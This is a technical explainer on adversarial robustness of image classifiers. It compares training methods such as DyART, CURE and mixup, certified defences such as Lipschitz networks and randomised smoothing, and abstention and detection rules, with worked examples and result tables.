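Here x̂ is the boundary point nearest to the image. If an update raises the score gap at x̂ by 0.5, and the gap changes by 5 per unit of distance, the boundary moves about 0.1 away from the image. A negative speed means the boundary is moving toward the image.

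In one experiment, a network with ordinary training and another with some adversarial training each received one step of adversarial training. Among correctly classified images with a margin below 8/255, the boundary moved closer to 28.8% in the first network and 29.4% in the second, even though the step had used those images.

Their own method, DyART, tries to reduce this conflict by giving priority to the images with the smallest margins. If R is an image's margin, its cost is

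cost = e^(−αR) ÷ α

up to a cut-off distance, and zero beyond it. A given increase in margin therefore reduces the cost most for the images closest to the boundary. With the CIFAR-10 settings, where α is 3 and the cut-off is 16/255, this preference is mild. An increase in margin counts only about 20% more for an image right on the boundary than for one just inside the cut-off. The cut-off itself probably matters more, because it keeps training from spending effort on images that are already safe.

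Finding the exact nearest boundary point for every image would be too slow, so DyART uses a smoothed boundary that is easier to locate. The smoothed boundary is never farther from a correctly classified image than the real one, so the distance to it is a lower bound on the margin.

In the ordinarily trained network, most images had margins below 4/255. One step of adversarial training moved the boundary closer to 29.2% of these images, and one step of DyART moved it closer to 15.3%. The gain in robust accuracy was smaller. The table shows the AutoAttack results for CIFAR-10 networks that Xu and colleagues trained with each method.

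| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | at 8/255 | at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.7% | 71.2% | 53.2% | 16.1% |
| TRADES | 82.9% | 70.7% | 54.3% | 21.6% |
| MMA | 83.2% | 64.4% | 44.0% | 13.8% |
| DyART | 85.6% | 71.7% | 54.7% | 20.8% |

At a perturbation budget of 8/255, DyART had 1.5 points higher robust accuracy than adversarial training and nearly the same clean accuracy. It beat TRADES by only 0.4 points at that budget, but its clean accuracy was 2.6 points higher. Almost halving the conflict in a single step led to a modest improvement, so the conflict is probably not the main obstacle to wider margins.

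MMA did worse than adversarial training at every budget, which contradicts the results of Ding's group. Xu and colleagues tuned each method to do well at 8/255, while MMA is designed to do well across many budgets. But this can't fully explain the result, because MMA was also nine points behind at 8/255.

### Flatter and thicker boundaries

Other methods change how the network's output behaves around each image. A boundary can be close because the loss rises more and more steeply on the way to it. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, analyse this with a quadratic approximation. Suppose the loss has to rise by c before the label changes. It rises at a rate g at the image, and its curvature ν is how fast that rate increases. Along one direction, the distance r to the boundary solves

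g × r + ½ × ν × r² = c

If g and c are both 1, the distance is 1 when ν is zero, 0.5 when ν is 4, and 0.33 when ν is 12. The image has the same loss and slope in all three cases, so only the curvature brings the boundary closer.

Their method, CURE, adds a penalty for curvature to the ordinary loss ℓ:

penalty = ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

This penalty compares the gradient at an image x with the gradient a short distance h away, in the direction z of a single-step attack. If the loss were linear, the two gradients would be equal and the penalty would be zero. CURE needs two gradient computations per image, compared with about ten for a strong attack, and it can start from an ordinarily trained network. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255.

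| Network and measure | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean accuracy | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, robust accuracy | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10, clean accuracy | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10, robust accuracy | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

Misleading gradients probably don't explain CURE's success. CURE's robust accuracy on the larger network was still 41.1% after 100 PGD steps, and a gradient-free attack found fewer errors than PGD.

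Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that low curvature is a cause of the robustness in adversarially trained networks. Their experiment is better evidence than a correlation because they reduced the curvature without training on attacked images. However, their penalty applies to the loss, not to the boundary. At a confidently classified image, the loss gradient is close to zero, so penalising differences between it and nearby gradients also keeps those gradients small. This keeps the loss low around the image and may push the boundary away even if the boundary does not become flatter.

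*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) proposes penalizing an upper limit on the curvature of the whole network, so that training doesn't have to measure curvature at each image. If no layer can amplify a change in its input, this limit is the sum of the layers' curvature limits.

*Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (Yang, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) introduced boundary thickness, another property that training can change. Along a straight line from an image of one class to a point that the network assigns to another, the thickness is the distance over which the difference between the two classes' probabilities stays within a chosen range, which was 0 to 0.75 in the paper. In the linear example, a difference of 0.75 corresponds to a score of ln 7 ≈ 1.95. The score changes by 5 per unit of distance, so the thickness is 1.95/5 = 0.39.

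Multiplying all the weights by ten reduces the thickness to 0.039 without changing the boundary or the margins. Thickness therefore partly measures how abruptly confidence changes, which doesn't matter to an attacker who only wants to flip the label. But when Yang and colleagues compared adversarially trained networks with different settings, those with thicker boundaries tended to have higher robust accuracy, while the average margin did not distinguish the more robust networks from the less robust ones. They could only estimate the margin along the direction of an attack, so the comparison may understate how well the margin tracks robustness.

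Mixup can thicken a boundary by training the network on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions. A blend of 70% cat and 30% dog, for example, has the label "70% cat, 30% dog", so the network's confidence has to change gradually between the two. Yang and colleagues added an eleventh class of pure noise to the ten CIFAR-10 classes and blended some images with noise. Compared with ordinary mixup, this raised accuracy from 78.5% to 83.6% on images with blur, bad weather and similar corruptions, and from 46.3% to 78.0% under attacks transferred from another network. Accuracy on clean images fell from 96.0% to 94.4%.

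Thickening the boundary this way raised robust accuracy from 2.0% to only 11.7% against an attacker with full access to the model and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Adversarial training achieves far higher robust accuracy. Thickening is useful mainly against accidental corruption and transferred attacks.

Designers can also build the shape of the boundary into the network. In *Tropical Decision Boundaries for Neural Networks Are Robust Against Adversarial Attacks*, Pasque, Teska and colleagues (2024) add a final layer that compares the network's internal representation of an input with a learned reference point for each class and picks the class whose point is nearest. The layer measures distance as the largest difference between corresponding coordinates minus the smallest, which usually gives a boundary made of flat pieces. They argue that this geometry may stop a well-known attack from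 finding the best change to the input. But an attack can fail for that reason even if the margin is no wider than before.

### Overfitting, data and size

Adversarial training is prone to robust overfitting. After a certain point, further training keeps raising robust accuracy on the training images but lowers it on test images. The boundary stays away from the training images, but not from new ones.

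A common remedy is to stop training early. Xu's group, for example, decided when to stop by using PGD attacks on 1,024 held-out images. Yang and colleagues found that early stopping, a higher initial learning rate, two kinds of penalty on large weights, and blanking out parts of the training images all thickened the boundary and narrowed the gap in performance between training and test images.

*Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), however, cites earlier work by Leslie Rice and colleagues, who found that classical regularisation could not prevent robust overfitting. The two findings are compatible if such general remedies reduce the problem without removing it. The 2021 paper reports that robust overfitting largely disappears when the network's activation functions, the simple curves that transform each unit's output, bend only gently.

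More training images also help, including generated ones. When Xu and colleagues added images from a generative model to the CIFAR-10 training set and kept the same network design, DyART's robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 54.7% to 63.9% and its clean accuracy from 85.6% to 93.7%. The nine-point gain in robust accuracy is six times DyART's lead over adversarial training in the earlier table, so in these experiments the amount of data mattered more than the choice between the two methods. The extra images probably help because they make memorisation harder and require the boundary to stay far from the data in many more places.

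The effect of network size is harder to isolate. In tests by Moosavi-Dezfooli's group, the larger network was 2.1 points more robust after adversarial training and 5.1 points more robust after CURE.

In July 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 model that *VanillaBench* listed from the RobustBench leaderboard for 8/255 was MeanSparse, by Amini and colleagues, with a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. It uses a WideResNet-94-16, which is much deeper and wider than the WideResNet-28-10 that Xu's group used for DyART. MeanSparse and DyART also differ in training method, so size alone may not explain the 11-point difference between MeanSparse and DyART with generated images.

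Robust accuracy had risen by almost nine points since the leading entry of March 2021, and clean accuracy by more than one. But attacks within eight brightness steps still succeeded on about one in five of the images that MeanSparse classified correctly. The newest models on the list are from 2024.

Robust accuracy is lower on harder tasks. The listed CIFAR-100 models averaged 32.1% at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and the ImageNet models averaged 46.7% at a smaller budget of 4/255.

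## Can a safe distance from the boundary be proved?

The robust accuracies in the previous section are upper bounds, because a better attack might succeed where the known ones failed. A proof can rule this out for an individual image by showing that no change within the budget alters the model's prediction. The proven distance is called a certificate or certified radius.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. Suppose a model still answers correctly on 70 of 100 images under an attack, and a proof covers 55 of those 70. The true robust accuracy is then between 55% and 70%.

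For each of the 15 images in between, either a better attack or a better proof would succeed. This gap can be very large. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) reports a CIFAR-10 network for which the proof covered only 0.8% of the test images at an ℓ₂ budget of 36/255, or about 0.14, but AutoAttack failed on 32.8% of the test images at a budget of 0.5, more than three times as large.

### Following the range of possible scores

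One way to prove that an attacker can't change a decision is to work out every score the attacker could produce. In the linear example, the score was s = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 and the input was (3, 1). With an ℓ∞ budget of 1, the attacker can choose any x₁ from 2 to 4 and any x₂ from 0 to 2, so the score lies between 1 and 15. Every score in that range is positive, so the system always picks A.

Interval bound propagation repeats this calculation for each layer of a network, using the output ranges of one layer as the input ranges of the next. The ranges tend to become too wide, because the method ignores how the values depend on each other. For example, suppose the first layer computes u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₁ − x₂, and the final score is u + v − 2. At the input (2, 0) with a budget of 0.75, both u and v range from 0.5 to 3.5. The method therefore puts the score between −1 and 5, and can't prove that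 it stays positive. But u is lowest when x₂ is −0.75 and v is lowest when x₂ is 0.75, so they can't both be at their lowest. The score simplifies to 2x₁ − 2, which never falls below 0.5 within this budget.

Convex relaxation keeps track of some of these dependencies by enclosing the possible outputs between flat surfaces. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) notes that convex relaxation usually gives tighter bounds than interval propagation, but interval propagation works for more kinds of network. Both methods need special training to keep the ranges narrow, and both take too much time and memory for very large networks.

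Exact verification always settles whether a decision can change within the budget, but for ReLU networks the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Researchers have mainly applied exact verification to small networks, such as aircraft controllers. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) notes that even the leading verification competitions include segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image, only if they have fewer than a million parameters.

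### Limiting how fast the scores can change

A Lipschitz constant gives a proof without tracing ranges through the network. Let m be the gap between the winning score and the runner-up, and suppose the difference between any two scores changes by at most K per unit of distance. Moving the input by r then lowers the gap by at most K × r, so the decision is safe within

certified radius = m ÷ K

In the linear example, m is 8 and K is 5, which gives the exact ℓ₂ margin of 1.6. For a deep network, the result is only a lower bound on the margin, because the gap may shrink at a rate below K on the way to the boundary. The linear formula from the first section was approximate because it used the slope at the input, but using the steepest possible slope instead gives a distance guaranteed to be safe.

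Researchers usually limit how much the whole list of scores can change. If the network has a Lipschitz constant of L, moving the input by one unit changes the list by at most L in ℓ₂. A change of that size closes the gap most when it lowers the winner and raises the runner-up by equal amounts, so the gap shrinks by at most K = √2 × L. For L = 1 and a gap of 1.0, a tie requires lowering one score by 0.5 and raising the other by 0.5, or a larger change. The certified radius is therefore √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 1/√2, or about 0.71.

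Some functions have no Lipschitz constant. In the DeepFool example, the slope of x₁² grows without limit as x₁ grows. The attention layers in transformers, the networks used in language models, have the same problem because they multiply quantities that all depend on the input. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) write in *Lipschitz Thinking* that they know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

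Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is also impractical. Multiplying the constants of its layers gives a valid upper limit, but often a very loose one. Suppose one layer doubles x₁ and halves x₂, and the next halves x₁ and doubles x₂. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. But together they return every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, and using the product makes the certified radius four times too small. With ten such pairs in a row, the radius would be about a million times too small.

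Orthogonal layers avoid this problem because they only rotate or reflect their input. This preserves lengths, so each layer, and any sequence of them, has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. The activation functions between the layers can still make the bound loose because they may shrink some differences.

Ordinary training steps would soon make a layer non-orthogonal. Brau and colleagues describe several ways to prevent this. A penalty can pull the weights back towards orthogonality, but it doesn't guarantee it. Another approach is to train a different set of numbers and compute the weights from them with a formula that always gives an orthogonal layer. In two dimensions, for example, training could adjust an angle, and the layer would rotate its input by that angle. A third approach changes the training step so that each update is a small rotation of the current weights.

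### LipNeXt

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used the rotation approach in *LipNeXt* to train much larger certified networks than before. They also replaced convolutions, which combine neighbouring parts of an image and take a lot of computation to keep orthogonal. LipNeXt instead shifts some of the network's internal features by one position up, down, left or right, and the orthogonal layers mix them. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it is such a shift, possibly with the sign reversed.

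The table compares LipNeXt on ImageNet with two earlier Lipschitz networks, LiResNet and BRONet. Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt models for the two ℓ₂ budgets.

| Network | Parameters | Clean, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, trained for 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
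| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At a radius of 1, the largest LipNeXt has more than twice the clean accuracy of LiResNet and a certified accuracy 8 points higher, but it also has about 40 times as many parameters. At the smaller radius, its certified accuracy is only half a point higher than BRONet's, although BRONet was trained with extra images.

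Changes of length 36/255 and 1 are both small for an ImageNet photograph, which has 150,528 values. Spread evenly, the first alters each value by less than a tenth of one brightness step and the second by about two-thirds of a step. Yet the network certified at a radius of 1 misclassifies more than half of the unaltered photographs.

Larger networks may still do better. In tests on 400 of the ImageNet classes, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers helped less, and going from 64 to 128 layers didn't help at all.

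### Relaxing the constant

Most Lipschitz networks, including LipNeXt, fix the Lipschitz constant L at 1. Chiron and colleagues varied L and found a large effect on CIFAR-10. Rescaling the scores of a trained network would not change its certified radii, but L affects what the network learns during training.

As the previous section showed, an image with a score gap of 8 has almost no further influence on training. A network with L = 1 can reach that gap only if the boundary is at least 8/√2 ≈ 5.7 away, but with L = 128, a distance of 0.04 can be enough. Training then does little to move the boundary farther away, although a certificate of 36/255 would need a gap of about 26. If L is very low, the network can't confidently separate images from different classes that lie close together, so its accuracy suffers.

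LiST, a method by Chiron and colleagues, adjusts L during training. After each pass through the data, it compares the network's confidence with its accuracy on held-out images, then lowers L if the network is overconfident and raises it if the network is underconfident. In an optional variant, the loss also subtracts a fixed amount from the correct score, which pushes the network towards a larger gap.

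| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| L fixed at 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% |
| L fixed at 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% |
| L fixed at 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% |
| L fixed at 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% |
| LiST | 86.6% | 34.5% |
| LiST, larger gap | 76.9% | 63.1% |

LiST settled at an L of about 35. Its main achievement is that its confidence is accurate, differing from actual accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points on average. It doesn't clearly improve the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. The larger-gap variant's certified accuracy was only one point higher than that of the network with L fixed at 4, and its clean accuracy was slightly lower. LipNeXt, a much larger network with L fixed at 1, reached 85.0% clean and 73.2% certified accuracy at the same budget. Fixing L therefore isn't a serious obstacle if the network and its loss suit the fixed value.

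### Certificates for a whole scene

A Lipschitz certificate needs only the scores from one run of the network, so a system can compute it while operating. Massena and colleagues did this for networks that label every pixel of a street scene. Certifying each pixel separately would be too pessimistic, because the attacker can change the image only by a limited total amount, which has to be shared among all the pixels.

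For example, suppose four pixels have certified radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the attacker has an ℓ₂ budget of 0.35. The attacker might be able to flip the label of any one of the first three. But flipping several at once requires a perturbation with an ℓ₂ norm of at least the square root of the sum of their squared radii. This is 0.22 for the first two pixels and 0.37 for the first three, which exceeds the budget. At least two of the four labels must therefore stay the same.

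The method produced certificates for images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in less than a tenth of a second. Massena and colleagues estimate that it is about 600 times faster than randomised smoothing, the main alternative for large networks.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, runs the classifier on each copy, and returns the most common label. It works with almost any classifier because it certifies the result of this vote rather than the classifier's own answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard guarantee in 2019.

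Let p_A be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the most common label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The vote can't change within an ℓ₂ radius of

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the same function as in Ford's formula for errors in noise. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, and R is 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64.

Averaging over noise makes the vote shares change gradually, however erratic the network is. For any label, Φ⁻¹ of its share can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. The gap between two labels' Φ⁻¹ values can therefore shrink by at most 2/σ per unit of distance. As before, dividing the gap by this maximum rate gives R.

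The guarantee is exact when the network's own boundary is flat. Ford's formula places a flat boundary 0.64 from an image if noise with σ = 0.5 causes errors in 10% of copies. Moving the image to that boundary puts half of its noisy copies on each side, so the vote is tied. No other boundary shape with the same error rate can produce a tie at a shorter distance.

More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise, so many systems clean each noisy copy before classifying it. They do this with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) found in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* that the cleaned images can differ substantially from the originals because the diffusion model estimates the noise inaccurately. They improved the results with a form of adversarial training, in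 which they trained the classifier on cleaned images whose noise was chosen to mislead it.

A single noise level also can't suit every image, so *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) chooses one for each image. An attacker might then change the image in a way that changes its noise level. To guard against this, the method also chooses the noise level by a smoothed vote. The final certified radius is the smaller of the radii for the noise level and the classification.

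The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at different ℓ₂ radii. The two rows with fixed noise come from Sun and colleagues' tests of an earlier system that combined a diffusion model with an existing classifier.

| Method | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| Fixed noise, σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
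| Sun and colleagues, noise chosen per image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, best result at each radius | 68–79% | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues also certified 29% of images at a radius of 3.0. These are the best results in the table, but they come from only 100 images, so the 64% at a radius of 1.0 has a margin of error of about nine points. Even so, 64% is far above LipNeXt's 22.4% at the same radius. Choosing the noise for each image was a compromise on ImageNet and did not beat the better fixed noise level at any of these radii.

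### Sampling error and cost

Nobody can compute p_A exactly, so the program estimates it from a sample and uses a conservative lower bound. Hedayatnia and colleagues used 100 copies to pick the likely winner and another 10,000 to estimate its share, and accepted a 0.1% chance that the resulting certificate was wrong. If the vote is too close, the program gives no answer.

If 9,000 of the 10,000 copies vote for the same label, the cautious limit reduces the radius from 0.64 to about 0.61. Sampling also caps the radius. Even if every copy agrees, 10,000 votes establish only that p_A is at least 99.93%, which gives a radius of 1.6 when σ is 0.5. This is why the first row of the table falls to zero at 2.0. Ten times as many copies would raise the maximum radius only to 1.9.

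Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% chance of error makes smoothing unsuitable where a guarantee has to be absolute. But this chance can be reduced with little effect on the radius. In the example with 9,000 votes, reducing it to one in a million lowers the radius from about 0.61 to 0.60 and requires no extra copies.

Computing time is the harder problem. A driving system, for example, can't wait many seconds for each frame. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original 2019 method used up to 100,000 copies of each ImageNet image and took about 110 seconds per image. At that rate, one graphics card would need more than 1,500 hours to certify all 50,000 images in the usual test collection. Newer hardware and fewer copies help, but Sun and colleagues still needed 14 seconds for a small CIFAR-10 image with fixed noise and 23 seconds with their own method. *Robust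 Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) reports 53 seconds on ImageNet, compared with 80 for classical smoothing.

Park and colleagues trained a second network to predict the vote share from the original image in a single run. They then subtracted a safety allowance from the prediction, set once using held-out images. The certified accuracy was within 0.84 percentage points of that of ordinary smoothing with up to 10,000 copies. After about 100,000 images, the method has saved as much computation as the training required.

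However, this guarantee is weaker. It holds with high probability for images drawn from the same source as the held-out ones, but an attacker's images don't come from that source. It also covers the slow vote, not the fast substitute that the deployed system uses, so an altered image might fool the system even when the vote would have been right.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also makes certification less demanding by accepting a guarantee that holds on average over inputs instead of for each one. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) treats the network as linear near each image and calculates the effect of noise directly. It reports certification nearly ten times faster than ordinary smoothing, but its radii depend on the accuracy of the linear approximation.

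### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only changes within its norm and radius. A sticker of 20 by 20 pixels covers less than 1% of an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. If it changes each of the 1,200 colour values beneath it by half the brightness range, the change has an ℓ₂ length of about 17, far beyond any radius in the tables. Rotating or shifting a picture slightly can also change many pixels. Cullen and colleagues note that the usual norm-based certificates are unlikely to cover such changes.

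A certificate for one norm can prove little about another. An ℓ₂ certificate covers an ℓ∞ budget only if its radius is large enough to include every change the budget allows. For CIFAR-10, the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 requires an ℓ₂ radius of 1.74. The method by Sun and colleagues certified 8.8% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 1.75, while MeanSparse, the most robust model in the previous section, withstood AutoAttack on 75.28% at 8/255. This comparison puts smoothing at a disadvantage, because the ℓ₂ certificate must also cover many changes that the ℓ∞ budget forbids, but it gives an idea of how much of the robustness seen under attack remains unproved.

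A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right. Cullen and colleagues describe a classifier that ignores its input and picks the same label 75% of the time. With σ = 0.5, smoothing would certify that label within a radius of 0.34 around every image. Researchers can exclude wrong answers from certified accuracy because they know the correct labels of their test images, but a deployed system doesn't have those labels. Even if the label is correct for the original image, it can be wrong for other images within the radius. Tramèr's group showed this with handwritten digits that people labelled differently after changes within the certified budget.

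A deployed system also computes its certificate around the image it receives, which an attacker may already have altered. Cullen and colleagues point out that an adversarial example can have a certificate of its own, so a certificate doesn't show that an image is genuine. It can still be useful if there is a known limit on how much the attacker can change an image. If that limit is 0.5 and the received image has a certified radius of 0.64, the original image must lie within that radius and have the same label, so any attack made no difference to the decision. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) addresses the separate task of proving that a system will detect an altered image.

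Publishing certificates can even help an attacker. An attacker who sees a certified radius of 0.64 can skip smaller changes, which saves queries. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

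## Should a system abstain when an input is ambiguous?

Training and proof are both meant to keep the decision boundary away from ordinary inputs. Designers can also leave a zone around the boundary in which the system abstains and either passes the input to a person or backup system or falls back on a safe default. An attacker then has to push the input across the whole zone to cause a wrong answer.

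### Chow's rule

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when a system should abstain. Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining costs c. If the most likely option has probability p, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p. The system should therefore

abstain if p ≤ 1 − c

If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of 0.1, the system should answer only when its answer is more than 90% likely to be correct. At 95%, answering has an expected loss of 0.05, so it should answer. At 85%, the expected loss is 0.15, so it should abstain. With two options, A and B, it should abstain when the probability of A is between 10% and 90%. If abstaining has a loss of more than 0.5, the system should always answer, because the likelier of two options has an expected loss of at most 0.5.

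In the linear example, a probability of 90% corresponds to a score of ln 9 ≈ 2.2. The score changes by 5 per unit of distance, so the abstention zone extends 0.44 units on each side of the boundary. The input (3, 1) is 1.6 units from the boundary. An attacker now has to move it 1.6 + 0.44 = 2.04 units to get a wrong answer, but only 1.6 − 0.44 = 1.16 units to make the system abstain. Widening the zone always makes it harder to cause a wrong answer and easier to cause an abstention.

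The system doesn't need exact probabilities to follow the rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) trains two classifiers with different cost-weighted thresholds. With an abstention cost of 0.1, one classifier checks whether the probability of A is above 90%, and the other whether it is above 10%. The system picks A if both conditions hold, picks B if neither does, and otherwise abstains. With more than two options, the system uses one classifier per option and abstains if no option passes the 90% threshold.

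### When the network is confidently wrong

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is optimal only if the estimated probabilities are accurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) expresses the optimal rule in terms of the difference between the estimated and true probabilities, but the true probabilities aren't available in deployment. An attacker makes the problem worse by searching for inputs where the estimates are badly wrong.

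Multiplying all the weights in the linear example by ten leaves the boundary in place but shrinks the zone from 0.44 to 0.044 units on each side. The attacker then needs to move the input only 1.644 units to get a wrong answer with more than 90% confidence.

Roos (2020), in *Utilizing a null class to restrict decision spaces*, found a similar weakness in a network that reads handwritten digits. Roos altered each image with a single gradient step just large enough to change the label. The network often gave the wrong label a probability of only about 50%, so Chow's rule would have rejected many of these images. When Roos made the changes 1.5 times as large, the probability often reached 90% or more, although people could still read most of the digits.

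### Giving unfamiliar inputs a region of their own

A digit classifier with ten options has to label every image as a digit, even a picture of a donkey, as Roos points out in *Using null samples to shape decision spaces and defend against adversarial attacks* (Towards Data Science). An eleventh option, known as a null or background class, lets the network answer "none of these". The network needs training examples of this class to learn to use it.

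Roos tried three kinds of null sample: random noise, the average of two different digits, and digits cut into tiles and shuffled. Half of the training images were null samples. Accuracy on ordinary digits stayed at about 99%, slightly below the baseline network's. Roos then tested the networks on images altered to fool the baseline.

Training on noise alone gave little protection. Training on averaged digits prevented nearly all wrong answers for changes of up to about 0.6 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and training on shuffled digits did so for changes of about 0.5 or more. Networks trained on both rarely gave a wrong digit for changes of any size, but they rejected nearly every image altered by more than 0.1, including many that people could easily read.

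This is weak evidence of protection against a determined attacker, because Roos never attacked the null-trained networks themselves. The earlier results on thicker boundaries showed that a defence can block most attacks transferred from another network and still fail against an attacker with full access. The digits may also have made the task easier, because their pixels are almost all black or white, and both the attack and the averaging turn many of them grey. Photographs already contain many intermediate values, so grey pixels would not reveal an attack.

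In *Explaining Adversarial Vulnerability with a Data Sparsity Hypothesis* (2022, first posted in 2021), Paknezhad, Ngo and colleagues also trained networks on artificial images, but without a null class. They wanted the boundary between classes to be as far from the data as possible, with confidence falling gradually towards it, whereas Roos wanted a tight region around each digit.

They created unlabelled images by adding very strong random noise to the training images. The noise in each pixel had a standard deviation three times the average distance between two training images. For each labelled or unlabelled image ψ, they also created slightly different neighbours ψ′ and added a penalty to the loss:

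penalty = ‖f(ψ′) − f(ψ)‖ ÷ ‖ψ′ − ψ‖

Here f is the network's list of probabilities. The penalty discourages abrupt changes in confidence, even in regions without training data.

The table compares ordinary training with this method. Distance to the boundary is the average size of the change DeepFool needed, as a percentage of the image's ℓ₂ norm. Imagenette is a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes.

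| Dataset | Training | Distance to boundary | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Ordinary | 20.3% | 98.3% | 0.0% |
| Handwritten digits | With noise images | 46.3% | 98.7% | 4.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 1.2% | 91.2% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | With noise images | 3.3% | 84.0% | 43.6% |
| Imagenette | Ordinary | 0.9% | 87.2% | 0.0% |
| Imagenette | With noise images | 2.2% | 84.9% | 0.6% |

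Accuracy under attack was measured only on images that the network originally classified correctly, so it isn't comparable with leaderboard scores. The boundary moved away from the images on all three datasets, but only the CIFAR-10 network became much harder to attack.

The smoothness penalty probably mattered more than the noise images. With a stronger penalty already in place, adding the noise images increased the distance only from 3.6% to 4.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 2.6% to 2.7% on Imagenette. Adding noise inside the network instead gave larger distances of 4.4% and 4.2%.

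Networks trained with the noise images were also less confident about classes they had never seen. This would make Chow's rule more useful, because the system would abstain on more unfamiliar images.

### A small gap as a warning

An attacker who can change an input only by a limited amount can't push it far past the boundary. If the scores also change at a limited rate, the altered input's two highest scores will be close together, which the system can treat as a warning. In October 2026, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* turned this observation into a proof. As with the Lipschitz certificates described earlier, let K be the most that the difference between two scores can change per unit of distance.

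1. The original image has a score gap of q in favour of its label. The altered image has a gap of q′ in favour of a different label.
2. To get from one to the other, the attacker has to turn a lead of at least q for the original label into a deficit of at least q′. The difference between the two scores therefore changes by at least q + q′.
3. A perturbation of length ε or less can change that difference by at most Kε.
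4. Therefore q + q′ ≤ Kε, which means q′ ≤ Kε − q.

The defender sees only the altered image, so it doesn't know q. But q is never negative, so q′ can't exceed Kε. A system that rejects every input with a gap of Kε or less therefore catches every successful attack within the budget.

In the linear example, K is 5, so with a budget of 1 the system rejects every input with a gap of 5 or less. An attacker can lower a score of 2 as far as −3, which flips the choice but leaves a gap of only 3, so the system rejects the altered input. However, it would also have rejected the original, whose gap was 2.

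The researchers tested the rule on SortNet, a network with a known Lipschitz constant. For ordinary networks, no useful value of K is available, so they estimated one for each image they received by attacking it. For the simpler of their two detectors, the formula reduces to trying to change the image's label within the budget and rejecting the image if that succeeds. The rationale is that an altered image's original has a different label and is always within the budget.

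The table shows the share of *unaltered* images that the detectors rejected at three ℓ₂ budgets. The first row is for the proven rule and the others are for the simpler detector.

| Network | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.3 | Budget 0.5 | Successful attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SortNet, CIFAR-10 | 10.5% | 31.5% | 58.5% | 100% (proved) |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 29.5% | 74.8% | 92.7% | 100% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 7.0% | 18.0% | 29.8% | 95–98% |
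| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 9.0% | 24.6% | 34.4% | 99.5–99.8% |
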